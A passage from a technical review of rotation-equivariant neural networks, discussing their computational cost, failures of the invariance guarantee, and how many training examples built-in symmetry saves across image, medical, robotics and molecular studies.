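For a group of n rotations, keeping the network's width the same divides the number of stored weights by n and leaves the number of multiplications unchanged. Keeping the number of weights the same multiplies the width by √n and the number of multiplications by n. Researchers usually choose the second option because it looks like the fair comparison. This is why Luu and colleagues' experiment needed four times the arithmetic, and C8, the group of eight rotations, would need eight times.

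Cohen and Welling claim in their abstract that their method adds "negligible computational overhead". Making the rotated copies of the filters does take almost no time, but the convolution that follows takes as much computation as an ordinary one with the full set of copies. The overhead is therefore negligible compared with an ordinary network of the same width, but not compared with one that has the same number of weights.

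After training, the rotated filter copies never change, so software can generate them once and run the network as an ordinary CNN. *Embedding Rotation Invariance for Provable Multi-Oriented Scene Text Recognition* (2026) compared two versions of a text-reading model, one with group convolutions and one with standard convolutions. Both took 12.99 billion operations per image and processed 31.4 images a second.

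### ConvNeXt-C4

The amount of arithmetic in a layer is a poor guide to how fast a full-size network runs. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026) measured that speed in *Benefit of Structured Representations* using ConvNeXt, a modern CNN that competes with vision transformers. Their version, ConvNeXt-C4, keeps the same depth and total number of channels but divides the channels equally among four orientations.

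A ConvNeXt block first applies a 7 by 7 filter to each channel separately. Two pointwise layers then mix the channels at each position, the first widening C channels to 4C and the second narrowing them back to C. In ConvNeXt-C4, the four orientations use rotated copies of the same 7 by 7 filter. A separate step mixes the orientations as in the toy example above, with the weights shifting by one place for each quarter-turn. The remaining pointwise layers process each orientation separately with the same weights.

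That last choice explains a saving that the 3 by 3 example didn't have. Each ordinary pointwise layer takes 4C² multiplications. The published totals fit a design in which the widening layer mixes orientations and still takes 4C², while the narrowing layer doesn't mix them and takes only C². Together they need 5C² instead of 8C², a saving of 37.5 per cent, almost exactly what Hölzl and colleagues report.

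They measured both networks on one Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics card, using batches of 256 images at 224 by 224 pixels:

| Measure | ConvNeXt | ConvNeXt-C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 50.3 million | 8.4 million |
| Operations per image | 17.4 billion | 10.9 billion |
| Training speed, images per second | 666 | 696 |
| Training memory | 20.2 GiB | 19.9 GiB |
| Inference speed at first | 2,321 | 1,089 |
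| After restructuring the code | 2,321 | 2,258 |
| After automatic tuning of both | 2,407 | 2,411 |

ConvNeXt-C4 initially ran at less than half the speed of the ordinary network, even though it had a sixth of the parameters and did 37 per cent less arithmetic. Its code did many small matrix multiplications, which are inefficient on graphics cards, and spent much of its time moving data around in memory. Hölzl and colleagues reshaped the features into large matrices, stored the rotated filters and merged some of the convolutions. Together with automatic tuning, these changes brought the two networks level in speed. They also found that ConvNeXt-C4 needed a learning rate about three times higher, so reusing the ordinary network's settings may give poor results.

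The 37 per cent reduction in arithmetic did not speed up inference. But the final figures show that built-in symmetry needn't slow a network down, at least for C4 at equal width on this card. ConvNeXt-C4 was also more accurate than ConvNeXt when both were trained from scratch.

Its standard version isn't invariant, though, because it passes the four orientation vectors to the classifier side by side, and the classifier can weight them differently. Only 69 per cent of its predictions stayed the same after a quarter-turn, compared with 66 per cent for ordinary ConvNeXt and 90 per cent for ConvNeXt with augmentation. Hölzl and colleagues built a second version for exact invariance. It treats the four vectors as a repeating signal and keeps the strengths of the signal's frequencies, which don't change when the vectors shift position.

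### Costs on other hardware and tasks

Built-in rotation adds more overhead on small devices than on a tuned graphics card. *S³E-Det* (2026) describes an object detector for images with extra colour bands and measures it on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a cheap single-board computer. Moving from no built-in rotation to C8 raised the time per image from 28 to 181 milliseconds and peak memory from 82 to 595 MiB. The energy per image rose from 0.16 to 2.03 joules, nearly thirteenfold, because the processor drew more power and ran for longer.

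The trade-off was milder in one study of three-dimensional data. In *Interpretable Brain Age Prediction Using White Matter Fiber Orientation Distributions* (2026), an equivariant network with 2.95 million parameters predicted people's ages from brain scans more accurately than ResNet50, an ordinary network with 46.27 million. Each pass through the training data took the equivariant network 406 seconds, compared with 258 for ResNet50 and 231 for an ordinary network the same size as the equivariant one.

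These ratios range from 1 to more than 6 because the comparisons hold different things constant. A claim that equivariance adds little or much overhead is hard to interpret unless it states whether the networks compared have the same width, number of weights or accuracy.

### Steerable filters

Rotated copies become awkward beyond quarter-turns. Software can't turn a 3 by 3 grid by 45 degrees without blending its numbers, and the number of copies grows with the group. Steerable filters avoid the blending by describing each filter with a formula instead of a grid. In polar coordinates, with distance ρ from the centre and angle φ, a filter is a sum of terms such as

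a(ρ) cos(kφ) + b(ρ) sin(kφ)

where k counts how often the pattern repeats around the circle. Training sets the functions a and b. Turning the filter by θ means replacing φ with φ − θ, and the identity

cos(k(φ − θ)) = cos(kθ) cos(kφ) + sin(kθ) sin(kφ)

shows that the turned filter is a mixture of the original cosine and sine patterns. The layer therefore only has to measure the responses to those two patterns. For a simple edge detector with k = 1, suppose the cosine pattern responds with 3 and the sine pattern with 0. The detector turned by 30 degrees would respond with 3 cos 30° + 0 sin 30° = 2.6, and nobody has to build the turned filter to find out.

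A network can use this in two ways. Luu and colleagues' C8 network uses the formula to make eight accurate copies, then works like any other group CNN. The other approach covers the continuous group SO(2) by keeping each pair of responses as the coordinates of an arrow, which turns by kα when the image turns by α, so the network doesn't need a copy for each angle.

Arrows need special treatment in every later layer. Suppose a feature holds the arrow (3, 0), which becomes (−3, 0) after a half-turn. ReLU would leave (3, 0) unchanged but turn (−3, 0) into (0, 0), so the feature's strength would depend on the image's orientation. Designers of steerable networks have to replace such operations with ones that act on an arrow's length. The convolutions also have to combine every kind of input arrow with every kind of output arrow, so the computation they require grows with the number of input kinds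 times the number of output kinds.

### A layer that outputs only invariants

*On Making SE(2)-Invariant Networks Optimal* (Karella, Allen et al., 2026) avoids this by converting the arrows to invariant numbers immediately. Its moment layer starts with steerable filters. Each filter's response, called a moment m_k, is described by a length |m_k| and an angle θ_k. If the image turns by α, every length stays the same and θ_k becomes θ_k + kα.

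The lengths are therefore invariant, but on their own they lose the relation between different patterns at the same spot. To keep some of it, the layer uses m₁ as a reference and computes

θ_k − kθ₁

The rotation cancels, because kα appears in both terms. For example, if θ₁ is 20 degrees and θ₂ is 70, the result is 70 − 2×20 = 30. After the image turns by 45 degrees, the angles are 65 and 160, and 160 − 2×65 is again 30. The layer outputs the cosine of this difference, scaled by a function of the two lengths so that very weak moments, whose angles are mostly noise, have little effect.

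The layer outputs only ordinary numbers that rotation doesn't change, so the rest of the network can use standard nonlinearities and normalisation. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of moments.

Karella and colleagues compared their network with an ordinary ResNet and with a steerable network for SO(2), built with the e2cnn library. Their own networks had 119,000 to 336,000 parameters, and the steerable ones had 362,000 to 469,000. The ResNets had about 375,000, except on the electron microscope images, where the ResNet had 11 million.

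| Images | Moment layer | Steerable | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 99.1% | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| Satellite scenes (RESISC45) | 85.8% | 84.0% | 84.3% |
| Satellite land use (EuroSAT) | 95.3% | 93.9% | 79.5% |
| Electron microscope images | 87.0% | 87.3% | 85.1% |
| Galaxies | 83.3% | 84.4% | 82.0% |
| Tissue samples | 92.3% | 91.6% | 91.4% |

The moment layer clearly did better on both satellite sets and worse on galaxies. The differences on microscope images and tissue are about as large as the variation between runs. The ordinary network was surprisingly close on most sets. Its poor result on EuroSAT may be due more to bad settings than to missing symmetry, since it beat the steerable network on the other satellite set.

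The speed advantage over steerable networks is more convincing. On the microscope images, one pass through the training data took 98 seconds with the moment layer and 227 with e2cnn. With more moments, single blocks ran up to 14 times faster. But Karella and colleagues don't report the speed of the ordinary network. Their filters are 15 by 15 pixels in the first layer and 11 by 11 later, because small filters represent smooth circular patterns badly. An 11 by 11 filter covers 121 pixels, compared with 9 for a 3 by 3 filter, so an ordinary CNN could well be faster.

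The paper calls its invariants "minimal and information-preserving", but its proof covers a larger set than the one the layer uses. According to the appendix, the simplified version can't tell all patterns apart. One result of using the cosine is that the layer gives a pattern and its mirror image the same output, because mirroring reverses the sign of every angle and the cosine of −30 degrees is the same as that of 30 degrees. A network made of such layers couldn't distinguish a "b" from a "d".

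The reference moment m₁ can also vanish at the centre of a pattern with exact three-fold or four-fold symmetry, because the arrows for k = 1 cancel there. In an artificial test with such patterns, the layer did no better than guessing, while a version that could choose another reference scored about 99 per cent. Karella and colleagues found that m₁ almost never vanishes in this way in the feature maps of real images.

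Karella and colleagues' network discards absolute orientation in every layer. Discarding it early, through pooling, hurt Cohen and Welling's network, but adding features that kept orientation didn't improve Karella and colleagues' accuracy on rotated MNIST. They suggest that later layers can work out relative orientation from where the invariant features lie. Discarding orientation probably also does less harm in their network because the moment layer keeps several lengths and relative angles, measured over a much larger area, whereas taking a maximum over four orientations leaves one number per filter.

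### Averaging over the orbit

Orbit averaging, which the earlier proofs used as a theoretical comparison, can also make an ordinary network exactly invariant to quarter-turns in practice. It rotates the input instead of changing the network, so it works with any trained network and needs no extra parameters or special layers.

An invariant output can still be wrong. If a network trained only on upright digits scores a digit well in one orientation and badly in the other three, the average can be wrong for all four. Orbit averaging therefore works best on a network trained with augmentation or with the averaging already in place.

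In the 3 by 3 example, running the ordinary layer on four turned images takes 147,456 multiplications and uses 36,864 weights, the same as the wider C4 layer. Turning the image has the same effect as turning all the filters the other way, so the four runs amount to a group CNN whose later filters only combine features from the same run. A true group CNN can combine features from different orientations in every layer, while orbit averaging combines them only at the output.

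Canonicalisation, an alternative that needs less computation, turns each input to a standard orientation and runs the network once. *On the Role of Rotation Equivariance in Monocular 2D-to-3D Human Pose Lifting* (2026) tested it on a network that predicts a three-dimensional human pose from joint positions in a picture. Canonicalisation raised the time per prediction from 0.39 to 0.92 milliseconds. Two networks with built-in equivariance took 4.28 and 14.38 milliseconds, though their designs also differed in other ways. Augmentation did not change the prediction time but tripled the training time per pass, from 11 to 34 seconds.

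Joint positions suit this method because software can rotate coordinates exactly. With photographs, the software has to estimate the correct angle from pixels and then interpolate. The spatial transformer that Quiroga and colleagues tested works in roughly this way, and it didn't clearly beat plain augmentation.

### The guarantee covers only the chosen group

The symmetry built into a C4 network doesn't guarantee that it will handle a digit turned by 45 degrees. Delchevalerie, Mayer and colleagues (2023), in *SO(2) and O(2) Equivariance in Image Recognition with Bessel-Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed how much this matters by training networks on about 12,000 upright MNIST digits and testing them on digits turned by random angles. All the networks had about 115,000 parameters except a ResNet, which was larger.

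Their own design describes filters with Bessel functions, which physicists use to describe waves on a circular drum. Like the moment layer, it measures how strongly each patch matches patterns that repeat around a circle. It then adds up the squared lengths of the responses, which don't change when the patch is rotated. Harmonic networks are an earlier steerable design for SO(2).

| Network | Upright training | Upright training, textured backgrounds | Training with random rotations |
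|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CNN | 42.8% | 34.6% | 98.2% |
| C4 | 68.1% | 45.4% | 99.0% |
| C8 | 68.8% | 45.8% | 99.1% |
| Steerable, SO(2) | 97.1% | 77.9% | 98.8% |
| Harmonic, SO(2) | 96.9% | 78.9% | 98.8% |
| Bessel, SO(2) | 95.2% | 84.4% | 98.9% |

After training on upright images, the networks built for continuous rotation lost little accuracy on plain digits, while the C4 and C8 networks lost about 30 points. A Bessel network restricted to smoother patterns did best, with 97.3 per cent accuracy.

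The C4 result is easy to explain, because a random angle can be up to 45 degrees from the nearest quarter-turn. No digit is more than 22.5 degrees from one of C8's eight orientations, so C8 should have beaten C4 comfortably, but it gained less than one point, and Delchevalerie and colleagues don't explain why. Luu and colleagues blamed the pixel grid when their own C8 network did badly after training on upright images. The grid can't be the whole explanation here, since the continuous networks handled rotation using the same images.

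When training included random rotations, the order changed. The C4 and C8 networks were slightly ahead of the continuous ones, and even the ordinary CNN was within a point of the best. On this evidence, someone who can augment freely has little reason to choose a continuous group. A continuous group is more useful when the training data lack orientations that appear later.

Delchevalerie and colleagues estimated that the Bessel network's arithmetic grows with the cube of the filter width, whereas an ordinary layer's grows with the square. They also found that ReLU and standard batch normalisation, which rescales features during training, usually made the network learn more slowly. They replaced both but could not explain the slowdown.

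### Striding, padding and mistakes in the code

The guarantee can fail even for rotations in the chosen group. As the first section described, a layer that moves its filter two pixels at a time can miss a strip at one edge of the image, which breaks invariance to quarter-turns. Edixhoven and colleagues measured the effect by training C4 networks on standard photographs and testing them on images in all four orientations. They made the networks' invariance exact or inexact by changing only the input size.

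| Images | Exact C4 | Inexact C4 | Ordinary CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 79.2% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.3% | 58.8% | 38.6% |
| ImageNet | 72.6% | 60.0% | 48.1% |

An awkward image size alone lowered the inexact networks' scores by 12 to 14 points. When they were trained on ImageNet, the equivariance error in their last stage also rose until it was higher than before training, because the networks learned to use it to tell upright photographs from rotated ones. Something similar happened on tissue images, where orientation has no meaning.

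The fix is to choose an input size for which the filter fits evenly in every layer. In *Group Equivariant Subsampling*, Xu, Kim and colleagues (2021) instead designed subsampling layers that preserve the symmetry exactly, though Edixhoven and colleagues point out that these need extra computation.

The effect of padding is less well understood. Most CNNs add a border of zeros so filters can reach the edge of the image. An even border looks the same after a quarter-turn, but when the content turns by 45 degrees the border stays upright, which may give a network a clue to orientation. Edixhoven and colleagues found that padding strongly affected accuracy on unseen rotations but had no explanation.

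Programming errors can do the same damage without warning, because the network still trains and gives plausible answers. In one example, which Luu and colleagues describe as "easy to get wrong", the code turns the filter positions in the opposite direction to the orientation slices. In a C4 network, this breaks equivariance at 90 and 270 degrees but not at 180, so a programmer who tests only with upside-down images won't notice.

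## How many training examples does built-in rotation save?

In theory, a network built for a group of rotations can learn as much from one example as an ordinary network learns from all the rotated copies of it, so C4, which has four rotations, would cut the number of examples needed to a quarter. Most experiments do show a saving, but the size varies widely. It was less than twofold for a network that aligns brain scans, while networks for recognising tumours did better with a quarter of the data than an ordinary CNN did with all of it. Many of the comparisons are uneven because the ordinary network had no rotation augmentation or did much less computation.

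### Linear models

Earlier theory mostly proved tighter upper limits on the error of invariant models. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021) point out in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* that ordinary training might still find a nearly invariant solution, in which case building in the symmetry would gain nothing. They rule this out for linear models, which predict a weighted sum of their inputs.

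Suppose that each example has d inputs, drawn independently from a normal distribution, and that the correct output is an invariant weighted sum of them plus random noise with variance σ². One predictor is an ordinary least-squares fit to n examples. The other is the same fit after orbit averaging. When n is greater than d + 1, orbit averaging lowers the expected test error by

σ² (d − m) / (n − d − 1)

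where m is the number of weights that an invariant sum can choose freely. A similar formula covers training sets with fewer examples than inputs.

A 3 by 3 patch has nine pixels, so d is 9. For a weighted sum of these pixels to be invariant under the four quarter-turns, the four corners must share one weight, and the four pixels at the middle of each side must share another. The centre pixel has its own weight, so there are three free weights and m is 3. With 20 examples, the ordinary fit has an expected error of 0.9σ² beyond the noise. Orbit averaging reduces this by 0.6σ², to 0.3σ².

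The ordinary fit would need 40 examples to do as well, and 280 to match orbit averaging with 100 examples. The saving approaches a factor of three as the training set grows, but never reaches four because a quarter-turn leaves the centre pixel in place.

### Kernel regression

Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, found the saving for a much broader class of functions. Kernel regression, as described earlier, predicts a label from an input's similarity to the training examples. They studied a version that also penalises complicated functions. With built-in invariance, its expected error beyond the noise is at most proportional to

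(σ² V / n)^(s / (s + d/2))

Here s measures how smooth the correct function is. V and d are the volume and dimension of the space of orbits, in which each orbit is a single point. The dimension is the number of independent ways in which one orbit can differ from another. Tahmasebi and Jegelka also proved that no other method can beat this rate by more than a constant factor for every function in the class.

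A finite group divides the volume by the number of rotations and leaves the dimension unchanged. Dividing V by 4 has the same effect as multiplying n by 4, so 1,000 examples with C4 give the same error bound as 4,000 without it, and 1,000 with C8 give the same bound as 8,000. How much the bound falls depends on the exponent. If s equals d, the exponent is 2/3, so C4 cuts the bound to 40 per cent of its original value and C8 to 25 per cent.

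A continuous group such as SO(2) reduces the number of examples needed by lowering the dimension d. It doesn't make one example worth infinitely many, even though it contains infinitely many rotations. For example, a function on the surface of a globe that stays the same when the globe spins depends only on latitude, so d falls from 2 to 1. If s is 2, the exponent in the error bound rises from 2/3 to 4/5, and ten times as many examples divide the bound by 6.3 instead of 4.6.

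For images, this second gain is probably small. If images in a dataset varied in 20 independent ways, SO(2) would remove only one of them. With s = 20, the exponent would rise from 0.667 to 0.678.

### What the theorems leave out

Both theorems compare a symmetric model with an ordinary one trained without augmentation, so neither shows that built-in symmetry beats augmentation. In kernel regression, built-in symmetry and augmentation can give exactly the same result if the kernel's value stays the same when both images rotate together and the training set contains every rotated copy of every image.

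1. As in Gerken and Kessel's proof, rotating the augmented set only reorders it. The penalised problem has a single best solution, so that solution must be invariant.
2. An invariant function has the same average loss on the augmented set as on the original images.
3. Fitting the augmented set therefore gives the same function as fitting the original images with invariance built in.

In this case, augmentation achieves the full fourfold saving in training examples for C4, but it takes more computation because the table of similarities between training images has 16 times as many entries.

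Trained deep networks may behave differently because their kernels change during training, while the theorem assumes a fixed one. Gradient descent also may not find the best solution, and an augmented network may lack the capacity or training time to learn every orientation, as seemed to happen with the Japanese characters. In those cases, built-in symmetry could save more examples than the theorem predicts. It could also save fewer, because C8 isn't an exact symmetry of a pixel grid and an ordinary network may learn some of the symmetry from the data.

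### Measuring the exchange rate

*Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) tested the prediction on an artificial task with an exactly known symmetry. Adly calls the study exploratory. The inputs were coordinates of points in a flat ring, so rotating them required no interpolation. The points' labels alternated around the ring, like the petals of a flower and the gaps between them. A flower with n petals looks the same after a turn of 360/n degrees, so its rotation group has n members.

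All the networks were small and fully connected, with 1,185 parameters each, so this isn't a test of CNNs. The equivariant version used orbit averaging over the n rotations in both training and testing. Adly repeatedly doubled the number of training points, from 50 up to 6,400, and recorded the smallest number at which at least three of five networks reached 80 per cent accuracy.

The table shows these sizes. "Saving" is the number of training examples the ordinary network needs divided by the number the equivariant network needs. The last column gives the same ratio from a smaller rerun with new random starts and a slightly different training procedure.

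| Petals | Equivariant | Ordinary | Misaligned | Saving | Saving in rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 800 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 800 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 100 | 800 | 3,200 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 200 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 8 | 2 |
| 12 | 400 | 6,400 | never | 16 | 2 |

In the main run, with four or more petals, built-in rotation reduced the number of training examples needed by a factor close to the number of petals. This estimate is rough because the training set sizes changed only by factors of two. With three petals, both networks succeeded at the smallest size tested, so the table can't show a saving.

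Adly summarised the pattern as an exchange rate, the slope β in

log₂(N_ordinary / N_equivariant) ≈ β log₂ n + constant

A rate of 1 means that doubling the group's size doubles the saving, as the theory predicts. The estimated rate was 1.28, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.92 to 2.05. This interval assumes that every entry in the table is exact, so it leaves out the variation between random starts. A second interval, which includes that variation, runs from −0.63 to 1.72, so it doesn't rule out a rate of zero.

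Adly lists the second interval beside the estimate of 1.28, but that interval comes from the rerun, where the estimated rate was only 0.47. The rate was lower because the saving fell to a factor of two for the two largest groups, as the last column of the table shows. Another run, with smaller steps between training sizes, gave a rate of −0.82 and an interval from −4.82 to 1.71, which is too wide to determine whether the rate is positive or negative. Adly also chose this measure after looking at the first results. Together, the runs support the claim that built-in symmetry saves training examples, but they don't establish a precise rate.

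The rate also depends on the target accuracy. In the rerun, the rate fell from 0.96 for a target of 70 per cent to 0.14 for a target of 85 per cent. Built-in rotation might therefore save far fewer examples when the network has to be highly accurate.

The equivariant network saved less computation than data. With 12 petals, it processed 12 copies of each of its 400 points, or 4,800 copies in each pass through the data, while the ordinary network processed 6,400 points.

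### Is any constraint helpful?

Built-in symmetry restricts what a network can learn, and many kinds of restriction can reduce overfitting. Adly included two controls to check whether the particular symmetry mattered. One was an ordinary network with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Its exchange rate was −0.04, so weight decay saved essentially no training examples.

The other control also averaged over n rotated copies, like the equivariant network, but turned them by 0.7 times the correct angle. With four petals, it used rotations of 0, 63, 126 and 189 degrees. It did as much computation as the equivariant network but needed 4 to 16 times as many examples as the ordinary network, and with 12 petals it never reached the target.

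Adly's most confident finding is that this misaligned constraint is worse than no constraint, but the confidence interval cited for it, 0.79 to 3.26, compares the misaligned network with the equivariant one. The direct comparison with the ordinary network gives an exchange rate of −0.77, with an interval from −1.93 to 1.48, which includes zero. The exchange rate measures only how the harm changes with the number of petals, and the harm was already sixteenfold with three. The table is better evidence for the claim, because the misaligned network did worse than the ordinary one in all five rows.

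The control's angles don't form a group, since turns of 63 and 189 degrees combine to make 252, which isn't in the set. The control therefore isn't quite a network with the wrong symmetry. Averaging over its angles mixes the outputs for petals and gaps without making the network invariant to anything. The result shows that averaging over the wrong rotations does harm, but a network whose rotations form a group that is wrong for the task might behave differently.

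### Augmentation in the same experiment

Adly also trained a network on all n rotated copies of each point but tested it on single points. In the main run, this network never reached 80 per cent accuracy with three or more petals, even with 6,400 examples. In the rerun, Adly averaged the network's outputs over the n rotated copies of each point at test time, and its accuracy matched the equivariant network's to the last digit after every pass through the data, in all 245 pairs of runs.

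They had to match because the two networks did the same calculation. In training, Adly averaged the outputs for the n copies and then computed the loss of that average, as the equivariant network does, so the only difference was the averaging at test time.

Standard augmentation computes a separate loss for each rotated copy, so the network is penalized for a wrong output on any copy. This experiment penalized only errors in the average output, so the network could still give poor outputs for single points. The earlier failure therefore doesn't show how many examples built-in symmetry saves over standard augmentation.

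Adly notes that the exact match also wouldn't extend to group CNNs, which combine orientations in their inner layers too.

### Microscope images

Medical imaging was an early application of group CNNs. Winkels and Cohen used them in 2018 and 2019 to detect lung nodules in CT scans. In *Roto-Translation Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2020), Lafarge, Bekkers and colleagues measured how group CNNs performed with different amounts of data on three histopathology tasks: finding dividing cells, outlining cell nuclei and recognising tumour tissue.

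Lafarge and colleagues trained their ordinary CNNs with random quarter-turns, and these CNNs had slightly more weights than the equivariant networks. They also tested the ordinary CNNs with orbit averaging, which makes this a stronger baseline than in many later studies.

With all the training data, the C8 network recognised tumour tissue with 89.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 86.3 per cent for the ordinary CNN without orbit averaging. For dividing cells, the F1 score rose from 0.556 to 0.626. (F1 combines the share of real cases that a network finds with the share of its detections that are correct, and 1 is perfect.)

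On the tumour task, C4 and C8 networks trained on a quarter of the data outperformed the ordinary CNN trained on all of it, even when the ordinary CNN used orbit averaging. This suggests a saving of more than fourfold, but the result is hard to express as a number of examples because the ordinary CNN's accuracy had levelled off. It was about the same with a quarter of the data as with all of it, and more images of this kind might never have raised it to the level of the equivariant networks.

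The ordinary CNN may have levelled off because it was too small to make better use of the extra images. Its middle layers had 32 feature maps, while the C8 network's had 112 (14 filters in eight orientations), so the C8 network did about 12 times as many multiplications per position there. On the other two tasks, the ordinary CNNs didn't level off in this way.

Networks with 16 orientations did worse than those with eight on all three tasks when trained on the full data, although the theory for kernels predicts twice the saving. Lafarge and colleagues suggest that keeping the number of weights fixed left these networks with too few distinct filters. In the middle layers of the tumour network, for example, the number of filters fell from 14 to 10.

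### Aligning brain scans

The saving was much smaller in *Rotation Equivariant Convolutions in Deformable Registration of Brain MRI* (Rezvani, Han and colleagues, 2026). Their networks bend one brain scan so that its structures line up with those in another, a task called registration. The researchers replaced the first half of an existing network, which extracts features from the scans, with a version equivariant to continuous rotation in three dimensions. They kept the second half, which predicts how to bend the scan.

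Both versions were trained on the full dataset and on smaller portions of it. The Dice score measures how much matching brain regions overlap after alignment. A score of 1 means they overlap completely.

| Share of training data | Ordinary | Equivariant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.684 | 0.690 | 0.006 |
| Half | 0.675 | 0.680 | 0.005 |
| Quarter | 0.665 | 0.673 | 0.008 |
| Eighth | 0.653 | 0.660 | 0.007 |

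The gap barely changes with dataset size, although Rezvani and colleagues conclude that it is larger on smaller datasets. They also say that the equivariant network matches the ordinary one trained on more data. It never quite matches the ordinary network trained on twice as much data, but it comes close once, scoring 0.673 with a quarter of the data against 0.675 with half. Interpolating between the ordinary network's scores suggests that it would need about 1.5 to 1.7 times as many scans to match the equivariant one.

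The networks were well matched in size, with the equivariant one having 96 per cent as many parameters and a similar number of channels. However, Rezvani and colleagues don't mention rotation augmentation, so this modest saving might be smaller if the baseline were trained on rotated examples.

The small saving isn't surprising, because heads in a scanner are nearly upright and the network rarely has to deal with large rotations of the whole image. Built-in rotation probably helps with local structures instead, such as the folds of the brain's surface, which run in many directions. An ordinary CNN can learn from those directions too, as it did with the eddies in turbulence.

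### When augmentation hurts the baseline

An augmented baseline is only useful if the augmentation works. In *Equivariant Conditional Diffusion Model for Head and Neck CT Image Synthesis*, Altalib, Li and Perelli (2025) trained diffusion models, networks that produce an image by gradually removing random noise, to improve cone-beam CT scans. These scans, taken during radiotherapy, are noisier and less accurate than standard CT. The models learned from paired scans of 259 patients.

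The researchers compared each result with the patient's standard CT scan using structural similarity, a measure on which 1 means identical. The C4 version scored 0.85, the ordinary version 0.82, and the ordinary version with quarter-turn augmentation 0.70.

Altalib and colleagues suggest that sharing parameters between orientations made the C4 network more sample-efficient. Like the turbulence comparison, their experiment used only one amount of training data, so it can't show how many examples the symmetry saved. They also don't report the networks' parameter counts.

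The C4 network's lead of 0.15 over the ordinary network trained with augmentation is weak evidence for built-in symmetry. Augmentation lowered the ordinary network's score by 0.12, which suggests that it needed more capacity, longer training or different settings. The C4 network's lead of 0.03 over the ordinary network trained without augmentation is a fairer estimate of the benefit, though the two networks may have differed in size.

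Song, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem with one of the two robot grasping systems in *Equivariant Volumetric Grasping*, but they tested several amounts of training data. The systems use a depth image of objects on a table to predict where a robot should grip and how it should turn its gripper. Objects on a table mostly rotate around the vertical axis, so Song and colleagues built in only quarter-turns around that axis. They compared each equivariant system with an ordinary version trained with and without quarter-turn augmentation.

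The equivariant systems generally did best at each amount of data. In one exception, an augmented baseline cleared slightly more objects from the table when both systems trained on 80 per cent of the data. Song and colleagues present these results as curves and don't estimate how many examples the symmetry saved.

For the first system, the main part of the ordinary network did the same amount of arithmetic as the equivariant one and had four times as many parameters (1.69 million against 0.42 million). Extra computation therefore can't explain the equivariant network's lead, though it might in the histopathology study.

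In the second system, augmentation generally made the ordinary network's grasps less successful. Song and colleagues point out that rotated copies add no new arrangements of objects, but the network has to learn four versions of every grasp with the same capacity and training time. They think this is especially hard for a system that must predict several possible gripper orientations for each location.

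Augmentation made the first system more consistent at predicting whether a location was suitable for gripping when the scene made a quarter-turn. But its predicted gripper orientations didn't turn reliably with the scene. The network had learned approximate invariance for one output but not equivariance for the other. This fits the results on spherical images, where augmentation worked better for classification than for segmentation.

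### Molecules and very small training sets

*Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (Gerhartz, Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2025) reports an exception to the common advice to build in symmetry when data are scarce. The exception occurs in networks that predict the properties of molecules. These networks, which aren't CNNs, represent a molecule as a set of atoms that exchange information with their neighbours. Their symmetry group contains all rotations and reflections in three dimensions.

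Gerhartz and colleagues tested equivariant networks that describe each atom's surroundings in a local coordinate system that turns with the molecule. They compared these with augmented networks, which lacked the local coordinates and trained on randomly transformed molecules instead. The equivariant networks' error fell faster as the training set grew, but the augmented networks had lower error when there was little data. Gerhartz and colleagues note that earlier work by the same group found this pattern with a different architecture and dataset.

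The equivariant network's faster improvement resembles Tahmasebi and Jegelka's prediction that a continuous group lowers the effective dimension, which makes the error fall more steeply. But their theory compares invariant models with models trained without augmentation, so it doesn't predict which method should be more accurate with the smallest training sets. A fixed multiplier, such as four for C4, can't describe this result either, because the augmented network needed fewer examples to reach a modest accuracy, while the equivariant one improved faster from there.

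Gerhartz and colleagues don't explain why augmentation did better with little data. One possibility is that the equivariant networks also had to learn how to choose good local coordinates, which may take more than a few examples. Group CNNs don't have to learn this, because their designers fix the rotations in advance. Comparing a group CNN with a well-trained augmented CNN on very small image sets, with equal computation, would show whether augmentation also does better there.

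## Does the advantage last with large datasets and pre-training?

The advantage of built-in rotational symmetry shrinks as training sets grow, at least for CNNs that classify upright photographs. Pre-training, or training a network on a large general dataset before adapting it to a smaller one, can reverse the advantage. Results for other kinds of network are mixed. In one experiment, equivariant transformers kept their lead at every amount of computation, but some of the most accurate models of molecules have no built-in rotational symmetry.

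### ConvNeXt-C4 on nine image collections

Hölzl and colleagues compared ConvNeXt-C4, the fast C4 network described earlier, with ordinary ConvNeXt on nine labelled image datasets. The training sets ranged from about 3,300 photographs of cats and dogs (Oxford Pets) to 262,000 patches of tissue (PCam). They trained each network from random weights three times on each dataset. They also pre-trained both networks on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs, and then continued training for 30 passes through each smaller dataset.

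The table lists the collections from smallest to largest training set. The first three results columns are for networks trained from scratch, and "augmented" means trained with random quarter-turns.

| Images | Ordinary | Ordinary, augmented | C4 | Ordinary, pre-trained | C4, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 56.1% | 47.0% | 71.4% | 95.7% | 94.3% |
| Aircraft | 29.1% | 16.0% | 57.0% | 86.3% | 82.2% |
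| Office-Home (household objects) | 54.7% | 39.9% | 65.8% | 87.8% | 86.5% |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 54.8% | 42.7% | 67.8% | 93.7% | 91.5% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 35.8% | 25.1% | 38.5% | 67.0% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.1% | 60.8% | 75.7% | 70.0% | 62.5% |
| MINC-2500 (materials) | 64.1% | 63.1% | 67.6% | 84.2% | 80.8% |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 69.4% | 68.9% | 79.0% | 85.2% | 84.1% |
| PCam (tissue) | 83.2% | 82.5% | 85.0% | 90.4% | 90.0% |

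When trained from scratch, the C4 network scored higher on every collection and in all 27 pairs of runs, by 10.26 points on average. It also kept its lead on images from other sources. For example, after training on Oxford Pets, it led by 15 points on a separate collection of dog images.

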